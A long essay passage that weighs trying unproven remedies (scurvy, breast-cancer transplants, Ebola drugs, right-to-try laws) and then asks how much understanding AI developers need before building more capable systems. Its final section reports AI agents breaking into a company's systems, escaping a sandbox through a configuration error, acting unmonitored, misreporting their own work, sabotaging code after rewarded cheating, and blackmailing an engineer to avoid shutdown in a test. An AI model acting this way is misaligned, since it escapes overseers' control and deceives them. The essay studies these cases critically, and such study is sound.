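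Some doctors then gave up on citrus altogether and blamed poisons in badly preserved meat. Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901–04 inspected its tinned food carefully, but scurvy still broke out. The men recovered after they began eating fresh seal meat, which contains some vitamin C. Their recovery also fitted the theory of poisoned meat, so it seemed to support a mistaken explanation.

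In Norway in 1907, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs fed mainly on grain developed scurvy, and that fresh vegetables and fruit prevented it. Researchers could now test foods on animals. In 1918 Harriette Chick's team in London used guinea pigs to compare lemon and lime juice, and found that lime juice was much less effective at preventing scurvy. Chemists identified vitamin C in 1932.

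The navy could have avoided this mistake without knowing about vitamins, by comparing lime juice with lemon juice in men who had scurvy. But it had also changed its suppliers, its bottles and the time it stored the juice, and it could not run a new trial for every change. It had to decide which changes might matter, and the theory that acid cured scurvy implied that switching from lemons to limes did not. Modern manufacturers who copy an approved drug usually have to show only that their copy delivers the same active ingredient to the blood at the same rate. To do this they have to know what the ingredient is, though they do not need to know how it works.

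### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

Women with advanced breast cancer had less time to wait for evidence than Lind's sailors or the patients in CAST. In the 1980s, most women whose cancer had spread to other organs died within two or three years. Chemotherapy slowed the disease, but doctors had to limit the dose because it also destroyed the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Some specialists proposed removing some of a patient's marrow, giving her a dose several times higher than usual, and then returning the marrow so that she could make blood again.

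The idea had good support in the laboratory, where higher doses killed more cancer cells. In early studies of patients, more tumours shrank than doctors expected from ordinary chemotherapy, and some women were still alive years later. But these studies had no control groups. The doctors compared their patients with earlier patients, although they usually accepted only women who were young, otherwise healthy and already responding to treatment.

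In 1997, doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston estimated how much this selection mattered by looking back at 1,581 women with advanced breast cancer who had received only ordinary chemotherapy. Those who would have qualified for a transplant survived for a median of 30 months, compared with 17 months for the others. A useless transplant could therefore have seemed to add about a year to patients' lives.

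Several groups had reasons not to wait for proper trials. Patients heard that the treatment was their best chance, and hospitals earned a great deal from it. Insurers refused to pay because they considered it experimental, but a transplant could cost more than $100,000, and many people assumed the insurers just wanted to save money. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, who had died after her insurer refused to cover one. Some states then passed laws requiring insurers to pay. Women who were sure they could get the treatment had little reason to enter a trial that gave them only an even chance of getting it.

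In *False Hope* (2007), a history of the treatment, Richard Rettig and his colleagues estimate that more than 30,000 American women had it. One of the main trials in women whose cancer had spread, led by Edward Stadtmauer, took about seven years to find 199 women willing to have their treatment chosen at random, fewer than one for every 150 who had a transplant. Stadtmauer and his colleagues reported in 2000 that 32 per cent of the transplant group were alive after three years, compared with 38 per cent of those who had continued with ordinary chemotherapy. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial showed no sign of the large benefit that supporters had expected.

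The most favourable results came from Werner Bezwoda in South Africa. American investigators who visited in 2000 could not find records to support his results, and he admitted misrepresenting them. In 2011 Donald Berry and his colleagues combined data from six other trials, covering 866 women whose cancer had spread. The transplants delayed the growth of the cancer but did not significantly lengthen life. The group also analysed 15 trials in women whose cancer had not spread to other organs but was likely to return, and found no significant improvement in survival.

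The argument that women with a fatal disease had nothing to lose was weak, because the transplant could take the time they had left. In 1989, 22 per cent of women in a large international registry died within 100 days of the transplant, although this fell to 5 per cent by 1995. Others spent weeks in isolation with severe infections and sores. The transplant had to be better than ordinary chemotherapy to be worth these risks, even though ordinary chemotherapy was not a cure. The argument was even weaker for women whose cancer had not spread to other organs, since many of them would have survived with standard treatment.

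The first women to try a transplant did not necessarily choose badly. In the mid-1980s the laboratory evidence gave some reason for hope, and nobody had yet shown that the treatment failed. The mistake was to keep offering it outside trials for another ten years, when a trial with a few hundred of these women could have shown whether it worked.

Some last-resort treatments work so well that doctors hardly need a control group. In January 1922, doctors in Toronto gave insulin to Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old boy dying of diabetes. The first extract did little, but a purer one brought down his blood sugar within a day. Other dying children soon recovered too. Almost all children with his form of diabetes had died before then, so a few recoveries were strong evidence that insulin worked. Treatments for breast cancer were much harder to judge, because some women live for years with the disease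 under ordinary treatment, and a modest improvement is hard to tell from luck.

### Unproven drugs for Ebola

In August 2014 Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and killing more than half of the people who caught it. No treatment had passed a trial in humans. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked a panel of experts whether doctors could use drugs that had only been tested on animals. The panel agreed that this was ethical in the circumstances if certain conditions were met, such as informed consent. Its members also agreed unanimously that there was a moral duty to test the drugs in the best clinical trials possible (WHO, 2014).

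The best-known of these drugs was ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies grown in tobacco plants. Two American aid workers infected in Liberia had just received it and were recovering. Later that month, researchers reported that all 18 monkeys treated with it had survived, even when treatment began five days after infection. Seven people received the drug before the supply ran out, and five of them lived.

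Four of the seven patients received much of their care in well-equipped hospitals in the United States or Europe. Of the 27 Ebola patients treated in those countries during the epidemic, 22 survived. With a survival rate of 80 per cent, the chance of at least five of seven patients surviving is about 85 per cent, even if the drug does nothing. If only 40 per cent would have survived anyway, the chance is about 10 per cent, which makes the drug look promising. Many of the 27 had also received experimental drugs, so nobody could separate the effect of those drugs from the effect of intensive care.

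In 2015, researchers began a trial called PREVAIL II, in which all patients received the best available standard care and a randomly chosen group also received ZMapp. The epidemic was ending, so they enrolled 72 patients instead of the planned 200. Of the 35 patients who received standard care alone and had a known outcome, 13 (37 per cent) died, compared with 8 of the 36 (22 per cent) who also received ZMapp. The researchers put the probability that ZMapp was better than standard care alone at 91 per cent, below the 97.5 per cent they had set in advance as proof.

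If doctors had then accepted ZMapp as the standard treatment and stopped looking, they might have missed better ones. Another trial, PALM, began in November 2018 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in an area where armed groups were attacking treatment centres. Every patient received one of four drugs. In August 2019 the organisers stopped giving two of them, including ZMapp, because the other two were clearly saving more lives.

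| Drug in the PALM trial | Patients | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 169 | 50% |
| Remdesivir | 175 | 53% |
| MAb114 | 174 | 35% |
| REGN-EB3 | 155 | 34% |

Every group in PALM received a drug, so we can't conclude from the trial that ZMapp is useless. It may well be better than standard care alone, as PREVAIL II suggested. But a doctor who chose ZMapp over REGN-EB3 because ZMapp had become famous in 2014 would have given her patient a much worse chance of survival. The panel's decision still seems right, because patients in 2014 had no better drug to choose, and the duty to run trials eventually led doctors to two drugs that worked better.

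### Conditions for using unproven treatments

WHO turned the panel's advice into a framework called Monitored Emergency Use of Unregistered and Experimental Interventions (MEURI). *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version, which has twelve criteria. There must be a public health emergency, no satisfactory proven treatment, and no way to start a trial immediately. The unproven treatment must have support from at least laboratory or animal studies, and its likely benefits must outweigh its risks. A national authority and an ethics committee must approve its use. Patients must consent, and doctors must monitor them and share the results.

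Mastroleo and colleagues describe this as an ethics of last resort. A doctor may not use an unproven treatment if a safer, more effective or less uncertain one offers a similar prospect of success. This is close to the definition of a desperate situation, but the framework also requires a positive reason for using the particular treatment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO accepted that doctors who could not run a trial could give patients blood plasma from people who had recovered, because its antibodies might neutralise the virus. WHO did not accept the tuberculosis vaccine BCG. The main evidence for it was that countries which gave it to newborns had reported fewer cases of COVID-19, but that difference could have had many other causes. Using the vaccine on adults might also have left babies without it. The framework prohibits harmful treatments, such as the industrial bleach chlorine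 dioxide, however desperate the patient is.

Plasma from recovered Covid-19 patients turned out not to help most people. About 100,000 Americans received it through an access programme that had no control group, so doctors could not tell how many would have survived without it. The British RECOVERY trial, reported in 2021, compared about 11,500 hospital patients who were treated with or without plasma. In both groups, 24 per cent died within 28 days.

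The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* has rules for trying unproven treatments on individual patients outside an emergency. The 2013 version allowed a doctor to try one when no proven treatment was available or effective, if she judged that it offered hope. The 2024 version allows this only if the patient also cannot join a trial. The doctor must take expert advice, weigh the risks and benefits, and get the patient's consent. She must also record and share data when appropriate, and avoid undermining trials. Researchers should afterwards study whether the treatment is safe and effective.

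Under the American Right to Try Act of 2018, someone with a life-threatening disease who has exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial may ask a company for a drug that has completed only the first phase of testing in humans. Neither the FDA nor an ethics committee has to agree. However, a company can't supply a drug whose trials the FDA has put on hold, as the FDA's *Right to Try* explains.

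| | Declaration of Helsinki (2024) | WHO framework (2022) | Right to Try Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Approved options inadequate or ineffective | Public health emergency with no satisfactory proven treatment | Life-threatening disease, approved treatments exhausted |
| Could a trial be used instead? | Only if the patient can't join one | Only if one can't start immediately | Only if the patient can't join one |
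| Evidence needed first | Expert advice and a weighing of risks and benefits | At least laboratory or animal data, and a favourable balance of risks and benefits | A completed first-phase trial |
| Who else must agree? | Nobody named | A national authority and an ethics committee | The company supplying the drug |
| What happens to the results? | Doctors record and share them when appropriate, and research should follow | Doctors monitor patients and share the data | The company reports to the FDA each year |

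Few people seem to have used the Act. According to the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*, companies supplied 12 drugs under it from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The summary doesn't give the number of patients. President Trump, who signed the law, has claimed that it saved thousands of lives. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (Kiely, 2026) reported that the White House gave no evidence and that researchers who study access to experimental drugs thought the claim greatly exaggerated. The FDA's summary also shows that the agency did not use results from patients treated under the Act when reviewing a drug for approval.

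The numbers are low partly because patients already had another route, called expanded access. The FDA reviews each expanded access request and allows almost all of them, so the obstacle the Act removed had rarely stopped anyone. Another reason is that companies can refuse. Reason's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* (2026) mentions their worries about cost, legal liability and the chance that a bad result could delay approval.

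Some states are going further. This summer, Montana finished writing rules for clinics that can sell drugs that have passed early tests. The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that a review board approves each drug without any decision by the FDA. Hamzelou (2026), in *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, reports that the early tests may have involved as few as ten healthy people, and that companies can set their own prices. In 2023, Montana dropped the requirement that patients be terminally ill. The argument for desperate situations therefore can't justify the law, because people with good alternatives can use it too.

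### Whether patients should choose for themselves

One argument for letting patients choose is that they suffer most if a treatment fails. People also reasonably differ about whether a small chance of recovery is worth spending their last months in hospital. The article in Reason argues that approval depends on what risks regulators will tolerate on patients' behalf, when it should depend on what risks patients themselves would accept. It adds that delay is often the worst outcome for someone who is dying. Regulators can expect public criticism if they approve a harmful drug, but hardly anyone notices when patients die waiting for a good one.

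Abigail Burroughs, who had cancer of the head and neck, tried to get an experimental drug, cetuximab, but did not qualify for a trial. She died in 2001, aged 21. The FDA approved the drug for her kind of cancer five years later. Her father's campaign group sued the FDA, arguing that terminally ill patients had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed the first phase of testing, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2007.

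Her story shows that waiting can harm patients, but most patients in her position would be asking for a drug that fails. BIO's figures imply that about 15 per cent of drugs that complete the first phase win approval. Those odds may still justify trying a drug for someone who would otherwise die soon, as long as it is unlikely to make things worse. Such a patient also needs honest information. The women who chose transplants for breast cancer had consented, but doctors had told many of them that the treatment was clearly better, when nobody knew whether it was.

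The argument for restricting access is strongest when it concerns other patients. Suppose 10,000 people will catch a deadly disease over the next few years, and a new drug is equally likely to save 10 in every 100 people who take it or to kill 5 in every 100 who would otherwise have lived. If everyone takes it, the average result is:

0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 500 = 250 lives saved

Each patient who thinks only of herself should take the drug, since it improves her chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points on average. But suppose the first 1,000 patients join a trial that gives the drug to half of them, and that it correctly shows whether the drug works. The other 9,000 then take it only if it does:

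(0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 25) + 0.5 × 900 ≈ 460 lives saved

The trial saves almost twice as many people, although every patient had good reason to want the drug immediately. Mastroleo and colleagues similarly argue that when individuals try to improve their own chances of getting an unproven treatment, they can prevent the research that would show whether it works. The trial also limits the damage if the drug is harmful, which is Taleb's condition for trial and error.

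A patient can answer that she has no duty to give up her own best chance for strangers. The 500 people in the control group have a slightly worse chance than they would with the drug, and some of them may die as a result. This objection has some force when she could get the drug outside the trial and has good evidence that it works. It is much weaker when doctors are seriously unsure, as they should have been about bone marrow transplants. In that case the control group may do better, as it did in CAST.

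Researchers can also design trials that burden patients less than many trials do. Every patient in PALM received a drug with some evidence behind it. Researchers can assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing better so far, or admit people who are too ill to qualify under the usual rules, as Burroughs may have been. When there are too few doses for everyone, as with ZMapp in 2014, some patients have to go without whether or not there is a trial. Drawing lots is then a fair way to share out the drug, and comparing patients who received it with those who did not helps show whether it works.

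## Whether AI developers must know why a system will be safe

A drug trial limits the harm from a bad drug to its participants, and researchers can stop the trial early. Yudkowsky adopted his rule about mined ground for a technology he thought would allow no such trial. He expected an AI much more intelligent than people to kill everyone if its builders got its goals wrong, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

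### A small target

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he had looked again, in late 2002, at the AI designs he proposed in 1997 and concluded that, as far as they made sense at all, they would have ended in disaster. He had once argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, and had even considered the risk of a fundamental mistake and given reasons for tolerating it.

Yudkowsky's case for a stricter rule starts from the claim that very few of the AIs people might build would do what people want. He concluded that a project that doesn't know how to build one of those few will almost certainly fail. He added that "if you do not know the rules, you cannot model the penalty of ignorance". Someone who doesn't know what makes an AI dangerous can't tell how much danger they are accepting. He compared builders who said they did not know that their plans could not work to a lottery player who asks how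 anyone can be sure he won't win.

But we only know that a lottery ticket will probably lose because we know roughly how many tickets there are. Yudkowsky needed similar knowledge about AI to say that the target was small, and someone who knew none of the rules could not have known that. He said he had worked out a handful of basic problems and other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those.

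Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that Yudkowsky's group would not be the first to build powerful AI, because it was one small group among many and was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. If someone else built it first, Legg argued, the group's careful work would probably make no difference. He also doubted that anyone could solve the safety problem without a concrete design to work on.

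Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that finishing sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome, and that a builder who saves time by skipping the safety work only makes the disaster happen sooner. Legg replied that doing better than the competition might not be hard, since most AI researchers he talked to thought the whole idea of safety was nuts. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would.

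Some invented figures show where they disagree. Suppose the careful project has a 2 per cent chance of finishing first, and an 80 per cent chance of building a safe AI if it does. If a rival finishes first, the chance that its AI is safe is 0.1 per cent. The overall chance of a good result is:

0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 1.7%

If the same people hurried, they might have a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. If the AI they built then had a 5 per cent chance of being safe, the overall chance would rise to about 2.6 per cent, and Legg would be right. If it had only a 1 per cent chance, the overall chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent, and they should have taken their time.

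Nesov thought that hurried safety work was worth almost nothing. He compared it to finding ten more bits of a 150-bit key at the last minute, when only 100 are known. The extra ten don't help, because a guess at the remaining 40 would be right about once in a trillion attempts. Legg's argument depends on safety being more like driving, where each precaution makes an accident somewhat less likely. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could show which comparison was better.

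Nesov allowed an exception. If disaster was otherwise 99.9 per cent likely, he wrote, people should go ahead with a plan that they knew had even a 1 per cent chance of working. Yudkowsky praised this comment and said he had wondered who was channelling him, so his rule was less strict than it sounds. Nesov expected such cases to be rare, because someone who understood a design well enough to know that it had a 1 per cent chance could probably find one that was almost sure to work. In some other fields, people can know the odds without being able to improve them much. Drug companies know fairly well how likely a new drug is to succeed, but they learned this from hundreds of earlier drugs, and nobody has a similar record for superintelligent machines.

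### Searching for stories of failure

Without such a record, a researcher can still look for ways in which a plan might fail. Paul Christiano, who works on the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment, described how he did this in *My research methodology* (2021). He wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. When he thought of a way to train an AI, he tried to tell a plausible story in which it led to egregious misalignment. If he could, he rejected the method, even if he had no idea how likely the story was.

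One method he considered was to have an AI predict what cameras would record if it carried out various plans, and train it on people's ratings of the predicted videos. In Christiano's story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the people rating the videos. It finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and makes them show a scene people like better than any real one. Christiano thought this was likely to happen eventually but far from certain. He rejected the method anyway, because he could find nothing in the story that contradicted what he knew about the world.

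He also tested the stories. One required an AI to simulate the physics of its surroundings in fine detail, including the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. But when he changed the story to avoid this, it still seemed to work, so he went back to improving or replacing the training method.

Christiano's test is formally a no-known-flaw standard, but it is much stronger than the version that required Thiokol's engineers to prove that *Challenger*'s joint would fail. A critic of one of Christiano's methods only needs a story of how it could fail that nobody can refute. The search for flaws is also far more thorough, because Christiano expected people to spend years trying to break a promising method, whereas somebody who merely knows of no flaw may never have looked for one. People had already broken several methods that looked reasonable, which is evidence that the search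 can find flaws.

A search that finds 95 per cent of flaws would still miss some. By the updating formula, a method that began with a 1 per cent chance of being safe would have only about a 17 per cent chance after surviving such a search. Christiano did not expect a proof of safety, because nobody can describe the world as precisely as a mathematician describes a graph, so nobody can list every way a method might fail in it. He thought experiments might still reveal failures no one had anticipated, and that a method which survived on paper would need a great deal of practical work before anyone could be confident in it.

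Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives the search for stories of failure at 25 to 50 per cent. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments mattered. His standard can reject methods that would have worked in practice. This matters little to a theorist, who can think of another method, but a company that applied the standard to all its methods might have none left to use. That would be a reason to stop only if the stories of failure were likely enough, and Christiano's approach isn't meant to measure how likely they are.

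### Whether most designs would be bad

One of Christiano's readers questioned whether we should expect disaster by default. The reader argued that although most possible bridges would fall down, you could reliably win money by betting that new bridges will stand, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Someone replied that this depends on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody could yet do the same for AI. A third reader asked whether bridges hadn't fallen down quite often before engineers had seen thousands stand or collapse.

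Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, uses the first reader's point against the idea of a small target. Some creationists count the possible proteins, note that hardly any of them work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. This would follow only if evolution drew proteins at random, but it modifies ones that already work. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96 per cent similar, so evolution can get from one to the other fairly easily. Similarly, Gyges argues, the fact that most possible minds would have terrible goals matters only if developers pick a mind at random. The closest thing to a random pick is an untrained neural network, which produces only noise.

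Training also explains why machine learning works without being understood. Developers choose a measure of success, and a program makes many small changes to the numbers inside the network, each intended to improve the score. Nobody needs to know what the numbers mean, just as the people who improved the wheel did not need a correct theory of it. The training data come mostly from people, so Gyges expects the trained network to have absorbed a good deal about human values.

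Gyges's main target is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Gyges also finds the same counting argument in their discussion of an AI that doesn't kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI would change people as people changed wolves into dogs, because we would not be its favourite among all the things it could make.

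Gyges is right that we can infer little from the number of bad designs alone. A thief who picks a lock by feeling each pin move has better odds than someone trying keys at random. This removes one reason to expect disaster, but a reason to expect safety has to come from knowing something about what training produces. Training selects systems that score well, and systems with quite different goals might score equally well during training.

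Soares uses human tastes as an example of the problem. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting tasty food rather than whatever food would best serve that purpose. They like ice cream frozen, for instance, but not melted. Critics reply that evolution shaped only how people learn, and that each person then acquires particular tastes by eating things and enjoying them. If training an AI is more like this kind of learning than like evolution, what the AI ends up wanting may be closer to what its trainers reward.

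Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster, but finds it hard to see how things could suddenly go wrong while developers take small steps, unless they have badly misjudged the size of a step or how well they understand their existing systems. So even on this view, developers need at least enough understanding to know when a step is small.

### The first real attempt

Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks that one large step is unavoidable. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he asks us to imagine a country that is considering making a man called Bob its dictator. To test him, people first make him mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses his power. If he behaves well, they learn little, because the townspeople could still beat him up or refuse him the job.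 His situation would be very different once the army obeyed him. An AI that developers test in a laboratory, where it has no real chance of taking over, is in the same position as Bob in the town.

A good theory of how the AI thinks could close this gap by predicting what it would do with real power. But Soares points out that theories of complicated systems often fail the first time someone relies on them in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, but a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light would miss its destination if engineers planned its route with Newton's equations. The only signs that the theory could fail were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

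His example also shows that an incomplete theory can be good enough, since Newton's mechanics will put a satellite into orbit. Soares recommends that people who must use an AI for something important choose the least demanding task that would serve their purpose. How much they need to understand therefore depends on how far the task is from conditions they have already tested.

Soares also worries that regulators could not tell a real solution from a fake one. One company would report that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its AI can't yet deceive people in tests, and a third that its AI behaves submissively. He would accept stronger evidence, such as researchers' ability to hand-write small programs that do part of what a trained network does, or to predict the network's strange mistakes before anyone has seen them. He would like regulators to let a company make its AI more capable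 only when the company understands the system fully and in detail and has a solid argument that the change won't be catastrophic.

This is close to Yudkowsky's rule, but Soares sees a problem with following it. Someone who understands an AI well enough to correct its aims will probably also see how to make it more powerful, and he expects the gains in power to come first. The research needed to meet the standard could therefore bring the danger sooner. So he considers a pause for more alignment research inadequate, and recommends stopping altogether and looking for another route.

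One reader of the essay objected that this gets the history of technology backwards. The Wright brothers built and flew gliders without first working out a theory of steering. They found that much of the published data was wrong, made their own measurements, and solved the problem of control once they had a glider good enough to practise on. People have learned about AI in the same way, since they could not study capable systems before anyone had built them. But the Wrights could crash a glider and try again, while Soares's argument is about a machine whose first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. If early failures will instead be small enough to learn from, the case for having a theory in advance is much weaker.

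### The dispute in 2026

Since Soares wrote, AI models have become far more capable without anybody understanding them the way he wanted. In *What Even Is This Timeline*, Zack Davis (2026) wrote that he would once have expected a serious plan for alignment to rest on a "deep mechanistic understanding of both intelligence and human values", with engineers who knew what each part of the brain does and how to write code that does the same thing. Instead, companies write a description in ordinary language of the character they want a model to have.

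The best-known description of this kind is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. It sets out the values and behaviour the company intends them to have. In a second post, *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026), Davis called this strategy "a bet on generalization", because Anthropic hopes Claude will apply the description sensibly in situations it doesn't cover.

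Some evidence suggests that the bet could succeed. Models trained to predict huge amounts of text have learned in detail about people and their morals. Companies can now train one model on another's judgments instead of human ones, and the results are good enough to sell. As Davis says, it's hard to see how this could work if a model's apparent grasp of goodness were a shallow illusion.

Other evidence shows how easily developers can guess wrong. Davis mentions models that endorsed Nazi politics after training on innocuous facts about Hitler's life. In another case, developers told models not to cheat in training exercises but rewarded them when they did, and the models went on to sabotage code in other tasks. Telling the models beforehand that cheating was acceptable in the exercises prevented the sabotage. Researchers now partly explain this by saying that a model learns what sort of character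 it is supposed to be as well as what to do. But they found the remedy because the problem had appeared in a model too weak to do much damage.

Davis thinks that calls to stop will fail because "you can't argue with success". People won't give up a model that helps them every day over a philosophical argument that the next one might be dangerous, and such arguments have been less reliable than track records. He adds that the argument might still be right. The present record comes from models that could not have seized power if they had tried, so it has the same limitation as the cattle's record on the path the farmer wants to use for his tractor.

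One reader of the second post replied that Davis's picture of a serious plan was a relic of older approaches to AI. The reader argued that a trained network is enormous because it has to capture countless particular facts and habits, and that there may be no short explanation of it. At most, people could guarantee that training will end up somewhere in a general region. Another reader answered that this made smarter-than-human AI more alarming, because people would then never understand such a system well enough to feel safe handing power to it.

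Both readers could be right, since the first was talking about what is possible and the second about what would be needed. If developers can't get the understanding they need, they have to avoid creating situations that require it. One way would be to make the AI corrigible, which means willing to let its developers change its goals. A mistake in its values would then be reversible, like releasing an insect that the farming district could easily remove, so developers would need much less understanding.

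Davis wants Anthropic to put more emphasis on corrigibility for roughly this reason. He objects to passages in the constitution that let Claude refuse instructions it thinks are wrong, as a conscientious objector would. The strongest counterargument is that a fully obedient AI would also carry out the foolish and cruel wishes of whoever controlled it. Nobody knows how to guarantee corrigibility, so relying on it is also a bet on how training generalizes.

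### Safety cases and tests

During 2026, companies had to decide how much evidence they needed before training their next models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases that developers would make before deploying an advanced system. But an AI can also do harm before it is deployed. In July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

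In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. This applies the positive-reason standard to training itself. In September, OpenAI published a proposal for making a safety case before training a new model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), didn't know whether the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be a great improvement if the company fully carried it out.

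In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, despite the safeguards OpenAI had tightened over the summer. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

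It is good news when a search finds flaws and someone fixes them, but it is also evidence that more remain. If two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it seems to find about 40 per cent of all flaws, and its 8 suggest a total of:

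10 × 8 / 4 = 20

Together the teams have found 14 different flaws, so about 6 are left. If only one flaw had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 80, with 63 still to find. The true number is probably higher than the estimate, because some flaws are hard for everyone to see. An estimate like this is more useful in a safety case than a statement that the company has fixed every flaw it knows about.

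In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses several layers of protection in case one fails. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before the public can use it.

Layers protect best when they fail independently. If three layers each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But an AI that is clever enough to get out of its sandbox may also be clever enough to evade the monitoring. If the first layer fails one time in ten, and each later layer fails half the time when those before it have failed, all three fail together one time in 40. A safety case that multiplied the separate failure rates would understate the risk by a factor of 25. To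 know which calculation is right, developers have to understand why each layer would fail, even if they don't understand the AI's thinking in detail.

OpenAI also tests how models behave, and in September these tests led it to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The model also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

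Anthropic's tests have revealed similar problems. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude 4 was the first family of models whose alignment the company assessed during training. One problem was that a model in a fictional dilemma might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models from other companies did similar things. Anthropic could infer from this result that its training had not ruled out such behaviour, but not how often it would occur in real use, because the dilemmas were invented.

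Failing a test like this is usually more informative than passing it. Suppose half of all new models are misaligned, and a set of tests catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the sound ones. A model that fails has about a 94 per cent chance of being misaligned, while one that passes has about an 83 per cent chance of being sound. If some misaligned models can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, as Soares fears Bob would, the tests might catch only 40 per cent of misaligned models, and a model that passes would have only about a 61 per cent chance of being sound.

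If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes its tests, they may have removed the cause of the bad behaviour, or they may have taught the model to behave well only in situations like the tests. Keeping some tests back until the end helps to show which happened. Knowing what changed inside the model also helps, and even a partial understanding would make a good test result more convincing.

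### If rivals will go ahead anyway

OpenAI was able to pause, but a company that falls behind might argue that it can't. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this kind of change is the one Legg made in 2008, that stopping only leaves development to less careful builders.

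A reader of Davis's first post took this view of Anthropic while calling the whole enterprise possibly the worst idea ever. The reader wrote that among projects with an excellent chance of causing human extinction, Anthropic "appears to be above replacement level", a sporting term for a player better than whoever would take his place. Yudkowsky had already answered this in 2008, when he wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve", since even the best project available could still kill everyone.

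His answer doesn't settle the matter, because someone who has only bad options still has to take the least bad one. If a superintelligent AI is certain to appear, and Anthropic's has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe while a rival's has a 20 per cent chance, it is better for Anthropic to build it first. But the rival may believe that its own system is the safer one, and so have the same reason to hurry. Each would then race because the other is racing, and together they would run a risk that neither would face if both stopped. The race may also leave less time for safety work. If racing raised Anthropic's own risk from 10 to 20 per cent, it would gain nothing by going first.

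The argument therefore depends on whether rivals would go ahead, and in 2026 they did not always. OpenAI paused its most advanced training and cancelled a planned release. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which he thought had the strongest model, respond by holding back its next large model until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up first. A leading company would lose little from such a conditional pause, and its rivals would see that they could hold back without falling behind. Mowshowitz also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

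This is encouraging but weak evidence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the cancelled release as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. It's harder to give up a model that is both dangerous and very useful. But as long as companies can still negotiate, or hold back while they are ahead, they are not in a desperate situation. If they went ahead, they would also be gambling with the lives of people who have no say in the decision and might prefer that everyone stop.

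Yudkowsky came to think that the situation was nearly hopeless. In a discussion published in November 2021, he said he could see no way out through hard work alone. He advised people to hope for a miracle, meaning a development that would prove part of his picture of the world wrong, and to prepare to take advantage of it without knowing what it would be.

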